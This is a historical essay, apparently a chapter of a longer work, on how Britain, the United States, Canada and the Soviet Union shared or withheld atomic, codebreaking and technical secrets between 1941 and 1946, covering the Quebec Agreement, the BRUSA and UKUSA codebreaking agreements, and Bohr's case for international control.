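The committee's case against sharing started from the premise that allies exchange military secrets only to win the war they are fighting together. The British had said they would not build production plants in Britain or Canada during the war, so knowing how the American plants worked could not help them fight it. Nor would the United States lose much by ending the exchange. British experience with gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium, was useful but not vital. The same was true of a group in Canada working on heavy water, which can be used in a reactor to make plutonium, another bomb material. Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water, which would slow the programme without crippling it. It might also withhold uranium ore, and the committee could not yet tell whether the United States could do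 without that. As for fairness, the basic ideas were common to both countries, and the committee considered plutonium an American invention.

It weighed stopping all exchange against opening everything, and recommended giving the British only what they could use at once.

| Part of the work | What the British would receive | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium | Nothing | They were not working on it |
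| Separation by gaseous diffusion | Full exchange with the firms designing the American plant | They had their own process well advanced |
| Plutonium and heavy water | Scientific research, but no plant designs | They were building no such plants |
| Bomb design | Nothing | The work would be done in a special secret laboratory |

The committee judged that the United States would gain no more if both sides shared (R, in the terms used earlier) than if only the British did (T). Greater trust in Britain would therefore not have changed the committee's answer.

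The premise was convenient, however. The committee looked well beyond the war when it considered American interests, insisting that if countries were going to use atomic power in future, the United States had to be one of them. It did not allow Britain the same concern. Britain had also let the Americans see the MAUD report while the United States was still neutral and the two countries were not yet fighting a common war.

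Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, approved the report, and the restrictions took effect in January 1943. British officials were furious. Anderson stopped scientists at the Canadian laboratory in Montreal from passing information to the Americans, so information stopped moving in either direction. Conant was unmoved, because he doubted that the British would have kept sharing if the Americans had been the ones to abandon the work. Britain's behaviour in 1941 gave him some reason for that doubt.

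### From Churchill's complaints to the talks in London

At the Casablanca conference in January, Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins told Churchill that the matter would be put right as soon as the President got home. Churchill cabled Anderson that he was receiving personal assurances, but that it seemed better not to telegraph instructions from there, according to a catalogue summary by the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). Nothing had changed by 16 February, when Churchill (1943), in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, asked for news and complained that the War Department wanted to hear about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

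Hopkins asked what exactly the misunderstanding was. Churchill sent a request for renewed cooperation on 27 February, with a history of the affair, and a reminder on 20 March. Hopkins promised an answer soon. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* records that the British Foreign Secretary was still asking for that answer in mid-April. Meanwhile, Bush told Hopkins that the policy was to give information to people "who need it and can use it now" for the war, and not to anyone who wanted it for later.

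Bush was willing to give the British something in return for their help, but on terms that required considerable trust. British scientists would hand over all they knew, the Americans would assess its value, and Britain would rely on American goodwill for a fair return. Villa suggests that the British refused partly because they had persuaded the Free French to give up their atomic research on the same kind of terms, and so knew that a "fair" return might be very small. They may also have suspected that by then they had too little to offer.

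Churchill arrived in Washington in May with studies of an independent British bomb project. On 25 May Hopkins arranged for Bush to meet Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to find out why the British wanted information they could not use in the war. According to Kimball, Cherwell said that Britain saw the bomb mainly as a way to restrain the Soviet Union after the war. Bush had already suspected that the British had postwar aims, but he had thought they wanted scientific and commercial prestige. Under his rule, either aim was a reason to refuse them the information.

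Roosevelt agreed to resume the exchange anyway. On 26 May Churchill told Anderson that the President had done so on the understanding that the weapon would be available for use in this war (Churchill Archives Centre (1943)). The day before, Cherwell had given Bush a different reason for wanting the exchange, but Roosevelt apparently did not yet know this. In the editors' view, he first heard it from Bush on 24 June (Bush (1943), *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting*). Bush came away believing the President was astounded, though Kimball warns that Roosevelt often let visitors think he agreed with them.

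Roosevelt did not tell Bush that day about his own promise to Churchill, so the restrictions stayed in force. Churchill complained again on 9 July. Hopkins then told Roosevelt that he had made "a firm commitment to Churchill" and had to honour it, according to *Quebec Agreement*, an online encyclopedia article.

Bush and Stimson met Churchill in London that month. Churchill said he had no interest in commercial uses of atomic energy, and the British explained that they wanted to be able to have atomic weapons after the war. In 1944 Bush recalled, in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, that he and Anderson had worked out the rules for wartime exchange from a memorandum by Churchill, which also contained political and post-war points. Bush recommended the rules to Roosevelt and expressly gave no advice on the other points. His recollection is better evidence than the encyclopedia article,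 which credits him with the five-point plan that came out of the meeting.

### Canada in the middle

Canada had uranium, a heavy-water plant under construction and the Montreal laboratory, and both sides wanted its support. Its mines mattered less than people at the time believed. By Villa's figures, Canada had produced 690 tons of uranium ore by the end of 1943, against 6,500 tons of much richer ore from the Belgian Congo and 2,000 from Colorado. Even on the most wasteful assumptions, the Americans would need 4,404 tons by February 1945, and could get 4,518 without Canada. The heavy-water plant was at Trail, British Columbia, but the United States was paying for it. Still, the Military Policy Committee had described Canada's ore as the best supply, and what officials believed mattered more in the bargaining than figures historians worked out later.

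C. J. Mackenzie, who ran Canada's part of the project, put pressure on both sides. On 11 May 1943 he warned Anderson in London that C. D. Howe, the Canadian minister responsible, would "certainly not support a team to compete with the U.S." Anderson then told Churchill that Canada could not break its uranium contracts with the Americans because its war production depended on American materials. A British bomb project would have needed Canadian uranium, so Canada's position badly weakened Britain's threat to build a bomb alone in the same week that Churchill reached Washington with his studies.

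In July Mackenzie reminded Groves that a government could easily break contracts with private Canadian firms, but assured him that Canada would never dream of it. On 28 July Howe ordered the main uranium company to deliver ore only on the government's instructions. Villa believes these steps pushed Bush and Groves towards a compromise, though this is an inference from the timing. Canada did not sign the agreement that followed but received a seat on the committee that ran it.

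### The five clauses

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. In the preamble, they reasoned that pooling British and American "brains and resources" might bring the bomb sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful (full text in Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943).

In the first clause of the Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, though neither could enforce the promise. Hardly anyone expected them to go to war. The promise mainly protected the British from being at the mercy of the only country with atomic bombs, since the United States would soon have them and Britain, at first, would not.

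The second clause of the Quebec Agreement required Britain and the United States each to obtain the other's consent before using the bomb on anyone else. This protected Britain, which lay within reach of any European enemy's retaliation, against a decision made in Washington without it. It also gave the Americans a veto over the use of any bomb that Britain might build. In 1945 Britain treated its own consent as a formality. On 30 April its military representative in Washington reported that the Americans would soon need a British view. Churchill and Anderson briefly discussed the proper form of consent, and Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July (Hymans 2009, *Britain and Hiroshima*). He did not consult his Cabinet or his chiefs of staff.

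Under the third term of the Quebec Agreement, neither country could tell anyone else about the project without the other's consent. The Americans had particular reason to want this, because Britain had signed an agreement in 1942 to exchange information on weapons with the Soviet Union, and French scientists were working for the British in Montreal. But Klaus Fuchs, who came to the United States with the British scientists, was spying for the Soviet Union. The British government did not intend to betray the Americans, so judging its intentions correctly would not have protected them from Fuchs.

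In the fourth clause of the Quebec Agreement, Britain gave up any claim to postwar industrial or commercial advantages beyond what the President considered "fair and just". Bush and Conant had suspected the British of wanting a cheap share in a new industry. The British feared that the Americans wanted the industry for themselves, since Hopkins had told their ambassador that some American officials meant to return to big business and keep control of commercial atomic energy. The clause satisfied the Americans completely and left Britain dependent on the goodwill of whoever was President. Churchill could accept this because he cared much more about having the bomb than about commercial rights.

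The fifth clause set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee was to agree on the programme, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. This addressed the British fear that American officials would shut them out again, since Britain could now take a complaint to the committee instead of sending Hopkins another telegram.

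The clause also set out who could learn what. Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange research freely, but only with those "engaged in the same sections of the field". The committee would approve "ad hoc arrangements" for sharing information on the design, construction and running of large plants. This wording kept much of Bush's rule. A British physicist could still learn about a subject only by working on it, and since most of the work was in the United States, that usually meant moving there.

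### The British mission and its limits

James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, arrived in Washington with Peierls, Oliphant and the physicist Francis Simon almost as soon as the leaders had signed. Groves showed the British a progress report he had just sent to Roosevelt, and the scale of the American effort astonished them. At its peak the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed nearly 75,000 people, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, about 51,000. About 30 scientists came with the British mission to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

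The British scientists at Los Alamos had access to work that the December 1942 rules would have closed to them entirely. Peierls, Frisch and four others led research groups. Frisch ran an experiment that helped establish how much uranium-235 the bomb needed, which made a test explosion of the uranium bomb unnecessary. William Penney, an expert on blast waves, was the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of Japanese target cities.

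Elsewhere Groves kept the British out. Chadwick visited Hanford once, and hardly any other Briton saw it. The Canadian laboratories received little American information. Groves's biographer Robert Norris explains, in a comment on Wellerstein's essay, that the agreement's "ad hoc arrangements" allowed Groves to control what the British learned about engineering. His control was incomplete, since people who designed a plutonium bomb at Los Alamos could not avoid learning a great deal about plutonium. But they did not learn how to build and run the plants that made it, which Britain would have to work out for itself if it wanted its own bomb.

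### How much Britain contributed

American and British accounts differ sharply on how much Britain contributed to the bomb. The official American history called the British contribution "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering side "practically nil", while British writers have claimed that their scientists invented the bomb. Groves's own assessment varied. In August 1945 he thanked Chadwick's mission for its "great contributions to the success of our project", but in his 1963 memoir he described the British as merely helpful. Neither statement is strong evidence, because Groves was likely to be generous in a letter of thanks and to favour the American side in a memoir about a project he had run.

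The governments could not produce an agreed version either. In 1953 Churchill asked for a joint history because he thought Washington knew too little about what Britain had done. Canada had its own contribution added, and the draft went through many revisions but was never published. The United States quietly declassified it in 1961 (University of Toronto).

Lee concludes that the Americans would have built a bomb before Germany without any British help, but perhaps not by August 1945. That seems right, and the strongest evidence predates the mission. By November 1941 an American committee had reached much the same conclusions as MAUD, estimating that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). But Bush had taken the British findings to Roosevelt a month earlier, without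 waiting for that committee. Gaining a month or two in 1941, and perhaps more at Los Alamos, could have mattered a good deal because the bomb was ready only in the last weeks of the war.

### What closed the deal

Friendship alone can't explain the agreement. Britain declined to share in 1941, when it was on close terms with the United States, and the United States declined in late 1942, when the two countries were fighting side by side. Each time, the country that was ahead expected to gain little from its partner and preferred to keep its lead. Roosevelt's personal assurances at Casablanca and in Washington did not reopen the exchange, nor did whatever he had said at Hyde Park.

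Roosevelt's tie with Churchill was still necessary. Bush and Conant, who knew the project best, wanted to keep the restrictions, and Stimson and Marshall had approved them. If speeding up the bomb had been the only consideration, they would probably have won. Roosevelt overruled them because he had given Churchill his word, and Hopkins told him to keep it. Few foreign leaders could have asked the President for the same favour so many times over a year and still been heard.

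Roosevelt may also have received something in return. Villa and Lee both describe a trade in which Churchill gave way over the invasion of France, but Villa says Churchill accepted the American timing, while Lee says he accepted an American commander. The agreement mentions neither, and the British and American chiefs of staff had already adopted a target date of 1 May 1944 when they met in Washington in May 1943. A trade is plausible, since the officials Bush consulted were also the keenest supporters of the invasion, but the evidence is circumstantial.

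Britain's threat to build the bomb alone was weak, because it had no production plants and Canada had refused to back a rival project. Even so, at least one of Churchill's advisers believed as late as April 1943 that Britain could still beat the Americans to the bomb. At most, the Americans may have preferred a Britain bound by an agreement to one free to build a bomb after the war and share it with whomever it liked.

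The personal bargain ensured that there would be an agreement, but the limits on exposure largely determined what it could contain and allowed Roosevelt's officials to carry out his promise. The ban on telling third parties, the surrender of commercial claims and the case-by-case rule for plants met most of Bush's objections without requiring him to think better of British motives, which Cherwell had admitted went beyond the war. Limits alone were not enough, because the British had rejected much tighter ones in January. They accepted the new limits because the agreement also gave them places at Los Alamos and seats on a committee.

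The British relied on trust more than the Americans did. The Americans limited what they stood to lose, while the British had little left to bargain with and had to hope for fair treatment. In May 1944 Churchill wrote to Cherwell that people might one day judge the agreement "too confiding", but that he had "no fear" that the Americans would "maltreat us or cheat us". In the same note he admitted that Britain could not have got better terms, so it is hard to tell how much he trusted the Americans and how much he was making the best of his position.

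The Quebec Agreement gave Churchill the least protection after the war. Its first three clauses had no end date, but the rules for exchanging information existed to bring the project "to fruition", so once the bomb worked an American official could argue that they had served their purpose. In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt tried to close this gap with a private note written at Hyde Park, which said that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan (Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944)).

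## Codebreaking: trust built in steps, 1941–1946

British and American codebreakers began sharing secrets in 1941, the year Roosevelt offered Churchill a joint bomb project, and they have never stopped. NSA's *75th Anniversary of a Key U.S. Visit to Bletchley Park* (2016) dates the relationship from 8 February 1941, when four American officers reached Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where Britain broke enemy ciphers. Officers and mathematicians built up the relationship over five years, without a single founding bargain between leaders, and one quarrel nearly ended it.

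Codebreaking carries an unusual risk because a broken cipher is useful only while its owner believes it is secure. A radar set, by contrast, goes on working after the enemy learns its principle, though the enemy may jam it or build one too. If the Germans had suspected that Britain was reading Enigma, the machine cipher their armed forces used, they could have changed it, and Britain and its partners would all have lost the source. The security rules attached to the 1943 agreement between Britain and the United States, which U.S. War Department (1943) prints in full, warned that a source the enemy suspected "would probably forever be lost to our cause" on every front.

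A partner therefore had little reason to leak on purpose, since it would lose the same intelligence. Carelessness was the greater danger. Every extra reader might talk, and a commander who acted too obviously on a decrypted message could reveal that the cipher had been broken. The US Navy also worried that the British would learn from American methods how to break American ciphers.

### A look at Enigma in return for Purple

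In September 1940 General George Strong, an American observer in London, cabled Washington to ask whether it would exchange everything it knew about German, Italian and Japanese ciphers with Britain. He had already raised the idea with British officers, apparently without asking anyone. The US Army was willing and the Navy was not. Sherman (2016), in *The First Americans*, points out that the Americans had little to trade at that moment. Army codebreakers did not produce their first complete decrypts of Purple, the machine cipher Japan used for its most important diplomatic messages, until 27 September. They also built a working replica of the machine. In October Secretary of War Henry Stimson won over the Navy Secretary, and Roosevelt approved the exchange. Sherman suggests that British frankness during the Tizard mission that autumn had helped persuade Stimson.

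The British were warier. Alastair Denniston, who ran Bletchley Park, wrote in November that progress on German and Italian ciphers was too important to "hand it over unreservedly". He thought that if the American expert made a good impression, Britain might be more open about Italian material and talk in general terms about intercepting German signals. Before the two sides had met, he was already planning to share in stages. British officials also had reason to doubt American discretion, because in 1931 the American codebreaker Herbert Yardley had published a book about his country's success in reading foreign diplomatic messages.

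"The Ys are coming!" Denniston wrote in his diary in February 1941, according to BBC's *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact*. The four American officers, led by Captain Abraham Sinkov of the Army, brought the Purple replica with them. Their hosts had orders not to discuss Enigma, but the Americans handed over Purple anyway. Colonel John Tiltman, who was looking after them, concluded that the ban could not last. He told Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, that collaboration would fail if Bletchley kept barring its visitors from about a quarter of the office. Menzies consulted the chiefs of staff and then Churchill, who agreed on 27 February. The talks were to cover how Britain's machinery worked but not the messages it produced, the reverse of a black-box arrangement.

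First the visitors had to sign a pledge of secrecy. Lieutenant Robert Weeks of the Navy had to promise to tell only his own chief, and only by word of mouth. The visitors were junior officers and doubted they had the authority to promise anything. Tiltman left them alone for an hour and a half, then told them that without the pledge the whole exchange would break down. They signed, and saw the bombe, a machine designed by Alan Turing that searched for the Enigma settings in use. Weeks took home a sketch of Enigma's wiring, but the visitors did not get a bombe or an Enigma machine because Bletchley had none to spare.

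Benson (1997), in *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II*, judges that the briefing gave the Americans too little detail to repeat the British success. Commander Laurance Safford, who ran the US Navy's codebreaking, later complained that his country had given Purple away for nothing. Decades afterwards, Sinkov thought the British had given more, counting Enigma. Safford was wrong that the Americans got nothing, but they could not use much of what they had learned for a long time because they were intercepting hardly any Enigma messages.

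The Americans handed over Purple first, which was good evidence that they wanted to cooperate. It was much weaker evidence that they could keep a secret, and the British could learn that only over time. Meanwhile, the two sides went on to smaller exchanges, which Benson records.

| Date | Exchange |
|---|---|
| February 1941 | In Singapore, the Americans hand over a Japanese merchant-ship code and a naval personnel code. The British share what they know of JN-25, a major Japanese naval code |
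| April 1941 | British and American units in Singapore and the Philippines set up a private cipher for sending each other results by radio |
| August 1941 | Denniston tours the US Army's codebreaking offices and arranges for a British officer, Major Geoffrey Stevens, to work there. Stevens stays until October 1944 |
| March–April 1942 | Tiltman visits Washington with instructions to hand over all of Bletchley's technical documents |
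| May–July 1942 | Major Solomon Kullback of the US Army studies at Bletchley, and returns with the wiring of the Enigma used by German agents and some of its keys |
| Late 1942 | Captain Roy Johnson becomes the US Army's first permanent liaison officer at Bletchley |

Yardley was still a worry. By 1941 he was working for Canada's new codebreaking office. Denniston told the Americans that Bletchley would cooperate with the Canadians only if they dismissed him, which probably delighted the American codebreakers.

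### The Americans build their own machines

Denniston and Tiltman both urged the Americans to concentrate on Japan and leave German ciphers to Britain. This was efficient and kept the Enigma secret in fewer hands. But from January 1942 Bletchley could no longer read German U-boat messages. The US Navy, which was also fighting the U-boats, began attacking the cipher itself and building its own bombes. In September the Navy told Bletchley's representative in Washington what it was doing.

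Commander Edward Travis, by then in charge of Bletchley's military work, went to Washington and reached the Holden Agreement, named after the American captain who signed it. Under the terms in *U. S. Navy Department Agreement with the Admiralty* (1942), Britain would stop breaking Japanese naval ciphers at Kilindini in East Africa and keep only a unit there to read messages using solutions that others supplied. The US Navy took command of a joint unit in Melbourne. In return, it promised to send the British its Japanese solutions and any intelligence relevant to the Indian Ocean. The two navies would work together on the U-boat ciphers. Frank Birch, who ran Bletchley's naval section, disliked the result because the British fleet in the Indian Ocean now seemed to depend on the Americans for its intelligence.

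Accumulated trust had little to do with this step. Britain had lost access to the traffic it was protecting, and the Americans were going ahead with or without British permission. Benson therefore objects to a British field marshal's later claim that Britain had "allowed" the US Navy to work on the U-boat cipher.

The US Army had no such leverage, and its quarrel with Bletchley was much worse. In December 1942 the Army refused to let Turing see a speech scrambler under test at Bell Laboratories. Field Marshal Sir John Dill, who represented the British chiefs of staff in Washington, asked General Marshall to lift the ban. Marshall replied that Britain was just as secretive with the US Army. Dill was horrified and promised that "we hide nothing".

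Strong, by now head of Army intelligence, did not believe it. His staff listed what they thought the British were withholding: German army messages, the traffic of German agents, material on "Slavic" countries, and Bletchley's high-speed machines. The British answered that American visitors had already seen the machines, and that the Americans had not mentioned one of their own until that month. As for the Slavic material, they said they had stopped intercepting Soviet military signals after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Benson notes that they resumed some of this work during 1943 without telling the Americans.

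Some of the trouble came from confusion. Turing's request had gone to the Army's Signal Corps instead of its intelligence division, whose officers thought he was trying to bypass them. In January Marshall wrote to Dill that Britain should not release any more detail about its most secret work, which was the opposite of what Strong's staff wanted. When an American general went to London to demand Enigma traffic, the British cited Marshall's letter, which the general had never heard of.

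Marshall's deputy let Turing see the scrambler in January, but the two armies still disagreed about where anyone could work on Enigma. Dill offered to show the Americans "everything in England" but reserved the right to refuse to let them do the work in the United States. In February William Friedman, the US Army's leading codebreaker, reported that the Army's own Enigma machines would be installed at Arlington Hall, near Washington, by April. The Americans also needed German messages to work on, and their listening stations were too far from Germany to pick up enough. The British chiefs of staff insisted that work on German army and air force Enigma remain under British control. By mid-March the War Department was studying what would happen if it broke off all exchange, while Bletchley's man in Washington hinted that Britain might do so first.

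Telford Taylor, an Army intelligence officer, advised that neither country's chiefs of staff would tolerate a break between the two. In a private memorandum, he wrote that the Army wanted a "foothold" in Enigma for now, and that "what we ultimately want is independence". British officials who suspected that the Americans wanted to do without them were therefore right.

### The agreement of May 1943

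In late April Taylor, Friedman and another officer went to Bletchley and spent weeks learning how it worked, while Travis negotiated in Washington. On 17 May Travis and Strong signed what is usually called the BRUSA agreement. Britain took main responsibility for German and Italian army and air force ciphers, and the United States for Japanese ones. Each would give the other everything it learned about intercepting and solving these ciphers, and let the other's liaison officers see all its decrypts. They also promised to warn each other if either discovered that someone had broken the other's ciphers.

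Special terms applied to Enigma. Americans would learn to break it in Britain, on British machines, and would move to other work only for very urgent reasons. Bletchley would supply what the machines at Arlington Hall needed, and Washington would research new methods.

The Americans also accepted the British security rules as they stood. Commanders had to burn messages based on Ultra, the intelligence from high-grade ciphers, as soon as they had acted on them. They could not attack a ship or a land target that Ultra had revealed until aircraft or ground patrols had also scouted it, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. They could not risk the source for a passing tactical advantage. Special British units delivered Ultra to commanders in the field, including American ones, and the director of the British codebreaking service made the final decision on what was safe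 to send.

These arrangements did much to solve the problem of checking that a partner is keeping a secret, which inspection usually can't do. The British supplied the intelligence day by day through their own people in American headquarters, so they could see how the Americans handled it and stop sending it if the Americans broke the rules. This raised S, the payoff for cooperating with a partner that lets you down. The Americans, in turn, no longer had to take Dill's word that Britain hid nothing, because their officers at Bletchley could read the decrypts.

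The agreement took time to work. Taylor's office did not cable its first German military Enigma message to Washington until 27 August. Menzies and others then had second thoughts about how much Taylor should see, and a further agreement in September let him choose what to send. By January 1944 about 250 American soldiers in Britain were intercepting and breaking Enigma traffic. By the end of the war, 43 American officers were handling Ultra in the field and another 15 at Bletchley or in London.

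Britain eventually shared more than the 1943 agreement required. The agreement covered only the Axis armed forces and secret services, but Britain later opened a "reserved" series that it had meant to keep from the Americans. The series included messages of the Vatican, the Jewish Agency for Palestine and the French secret service. This is the best evidence that working together had changed British minds, because the Americans had no obvious way to force Britain to share the series.

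### How much the steps explain

Codebreaking suited the gradual approach that Kydd describes, in which each side risks a little and watches what the other does. The partners could divide the work by enemy, armed service or cipher, and could share a method without its results, whereas an atomic bomb design could not be shared in small stages. Misplaced trust early on would have done serious but not always permanent damage, because ciphers change and a partner cut off from new solutions soon falls behind.

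Trust did not rise steadily. The worst quarrel came nearly two years after the visit to Bletchley, when officers had been travelling back and forth for months, and Britain conceded most when the Americans had their own machines. Those machines probably explain the timing of the agreements better than growing trust does. The earlier contacts mattered more in keeping the quarrel from ending the cooperation. Tiltman, for example, knew both organisations well enough to propose in January 1943 that the US Army accredit an officer to Bletchley with access to everything. Travis told him that Menzies did not approve, but the agreement signed that May contained much the same idea.

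Both sides continued to keep secrets from each other. From the start, the US Army ruled out any discussion of the machines that protected American messages. Before the United States entered the war, British intelligence was secretly collecting material in Washington and New York to help its codebreakers, and its targets included the Italian embassy. The concealed work on Soviet signals is more telling, because Britain resumed it in 1943, the year after Dill promised that Britain hid nothing. The partners trusted each other on the enemies they had agreed to fight together, but trusted each other much less on other matters.

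### Why it outlasted the war

On 1 November 1945 British and American officials met in Washington to discuss a draft peacetime agreement. The minutes of ANCIB (1945), the joint US Army and Navy board for communications intelligence, list Travis, Eric Jones and Harry Hinsley on the British side, with Rear Admiral Joseph Redman in the chair. All four had negotiated wartime arrangements with the other country, so they knew each other and knew how valuable the exchange was. The atomic partnership, by contrast, had depended on a promise from Roosevelt, who had since died.

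The two countries signed the agreement on 5 March 1946. NSA (2021) describes it as a commitment to share as much as possible "with minimal restrictions". The agreement was at first called BRUSA, like its predecessor, and became UKUSA in the 1950s. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade.

Mutual dependence best explains why the codebreaking partnership survived. Once the Americans had built their plants and tested a bomb, they could make more without British help. Codebreaking is never finished, because the other side keeps changing its ciphers and moving its transmitters, and Britain had listening posts and experienced people in places where the United States did not. By October 1944 the two services worked so closely together that Bletchley had agreed to give "full priority" to any Japanese naval work the US Navy assigned it. That work ended with Japan's surrender,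 so wartime habits alone would not have kept the partnership going. The partners also needed a new target, and as Forces News notes, the Soviet Union replaced Nazi Germany as the common threat. Britain could presumably now offer the Soviet signals it had been studying in private.

Secrecy also helped. The public did not learn what Bletchley had done for about three decades, and the two governments released the agreement itself only in 2010, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). By contrast, everyone knew about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, and Congress had to decide who would control it. The Pearl Harbor hearings did reveal the 1941 codebreaking mission in general terms, and Roosevelt's critics cited it as evidence that he had been leading the country into war behind the public's back, but even this did not lead to a ban on sharing.

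The McMahon Act of August 1946 barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets, but no law did the same for codebreaking. The agencies were therefore free to continue sharing, though this does not explain why they wanted to. Secrecy was part of the reason no such law existed, because few members of Congress knew enough about the agreement to try to forbid it.

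## The Soviet Union: an ally kept out, then offered international control, 1941–1946

From June 1941 the Soviet Union fought most of the German army, yet Britain and the United States told it almost nothing about their most secret work. If a common enemy were enough to make states share technology, the Soviet Union should have learned as much as any other ally.

The Soviet Union's allies did send it equipment. Roosevelt extended Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1941, and the Americans later delivered thousands of aircraft and several hundred thousand trucks. The Western allies mainly wanted the Red Army to fight, and this equipment helped it do so without teaching Soviet engineers much about American research. Britain had given the United States the magnetron because it needed American factories, but neither country needed Soviet factories to build its inventions.

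According to Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, the American diplomat Averell Harriman proposed a technical exchange agreement with Moscow in late 1941, like the one with Britain, but the Secretary of War's office and Army intelligence opposed it. The two countries then fell out over synthetic rubber, which the Americans badly needed for military tyres. In February 1942 Soviet officials offered to trade manufacturing processes, and the Americans refused. That summer a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch criticised the refusal and called for new talks. An American mission went to Moscow in December but returned without an agreement. By the time talks resumed in July 1943, American chemists had found their own process. One of Vannevar Bush's advisers complained that the Russians "got more than they gave". Turchetti thinks the quarrel ended any real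 chance of an American-Soviet agreement. Distrust played a part, but the Americans had also refused the Soviet process when it was offered and no longer needed it when talks resumed.

### The Anglo-Soviet agreement

In August 1942 Churchill had to tell Stalin that the Western allies would not land in France soon, and he offered technical information as consolation. In September the British and Soviet governments exchanged notes, which they never published. Each promised to give the other "on request all information" about weapons, devices and processes that it was using against the common enemy or might use later. Either could refuse a request, but had to give a reason.

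Most of what Britain handed over concerned radar. Relations were good enough in early 1943 for officials to plan a mission to Moscow under Henry Tizard, modelled on his visit to Washington. But Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, objected to giving the Soviets more, and in June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported difficulty assembling experts to meet the British. British officials also complained that the Soviets kept refusing their requests, including one for details of turbines designed by the physicist Pyotr Kapitza. Oliver Lyttelton, the British minister in charge, shelved the mission on 23 August 1943.

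The agreement alarmed American officials, who complained that nobody had told them about it. The British replied that Harriman had been present when Churchill made the offer, but Bush's office thought they should have consulted it instead. The Americans had reason to worry, because the agreement covered future weapons, and a British physicist in Washington had already asked what to say if the Soviets enquired about atomic energy. His superiors wanted him to volunteer nothing.

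The Quebec Agreement's ban on telling third parties closed this route but left Lyttelton with two conflicting promises. If Moscow asked about atomic research, Britain would have to refuse and give the Soviets a reason, but the true reason was a secret agreement with the Americans. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who advised the government, drafted a three-way treaty that would let any party refuse without explanation. Elbridge Durbrow, an American diplomat, liked the idea until he realised that the British wanted it partly to protect their atomic partnership with the United States. The American chiefs of staff thought the treaty unnecessary, and by March 1944 British officials considered it dead.

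Britain then did little to carry out the Anglo-Soviet agreement. Its officials sent Moscow minor information and avoided mentioning the agreement, in case the Soviets asked for more. According to Turchetti, the United States had released technical details of 246 items to the Soviet Union by the end of 1944, although it had refused a general agreement, while Britain had released only 11. These counts do not measure the items' importance.

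### Bohr's case for telling Moscow early

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British scientists working on the bomb, but he soon became more concerned with what would happen after the war. He raised this with Churchill in May 1944 and with Roosevelt that August, and later published parts of his memoranda in an open letter to the United Nations (Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*).

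Bohr argued that the American and British lead could not last, because any large industrial country would eventually be able to make atomic weapons. Without an agreement to control them, a permanent danger to everyone might outweigh "any temporary advantage, however great". Because this danger threatened every country, he thought it also gave rivals an unusually strong reason to cooperate. He therefore wanted to approach the Soviet Union during the war, while the three governments were still allies. He expected early consultation to create the confidence they would need for other agreements, and did not claim that they already trusted each other. His 1944 memorandum did not explain how control would work, but in March 1945 he added that every major technical enterprise, military and industrial, would have to be open to international inspection.

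Churchill was unimpressed. According to a recollection reported in *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2022), he told Bohr the new bomb would simply be bigger than existing ones. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt rejected the idea of telling the world about the project as a step toward international control. In the same Hyde Park note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they promised each other full collaboration after the war and called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

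Three days later Roosevelt asked Bush and Cherwell how far they trusted Bohr. Both vouched for him. But *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) summarised Bohr's plan as one in which Britain and America would jointly control the bomb and keep the peace, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bush himself feared that working too closely with Britain, without considering the rest of the world, would damage relations with the Soviet Union, but he did not say so because Cherwell was in the room. A week later he and James Conant advised Stimson to share scientific information with all countries under international inspection, and warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

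Turchetti attributes Bohr's failure largely to the existing agreements, since telling Moscow would have meant revising the Quebec Agreement. This can't be the main reason, because the agreement allowed disclosure by mutual consent, and Bohr had spoken to both Roosevelt and Churchill, who could give it. Kimball's explanation is more convincing. Roosevelt had known since at least September 1943 that the Soviets knew about the project, so telling Stalin about it would have given away little. But Stalin would probably have asked for more, and Churchill later imagined him proposing to send an expert the next morning. If Roosevelt then refused, he might leave Stalin more suspicious than if he had said nothing. Neither Roosevelt nor Churchill could see how to take the small first step that Kydd recommends.

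### What the Soviet Union took instead

Soviet intelligence learned of the British bomb project in the autumn of 1941. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister whose committee had reviewed the MAUD report, though Cairncross denied it. Klaus Fuchs began passing on his work at about the same time. He reported on uranium separation while in New York and gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, while at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of that design.

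Turchetti suggests that resentment at being left out may explain why the Soviets spied more. Resentment may have encouraged them, but Cairncross and Fuchs both started spying before Britain had signed its exchange agreement with Moscow, let alone abandoned it. Their spying was therefore not a response to the agreement's failure, though it gave Moscow secrets that no ally would have handed over. The United States also refused to supply its B-29 bomber, so Soviet engineers copied B-29s that had made emergency landings in Soviet territory.

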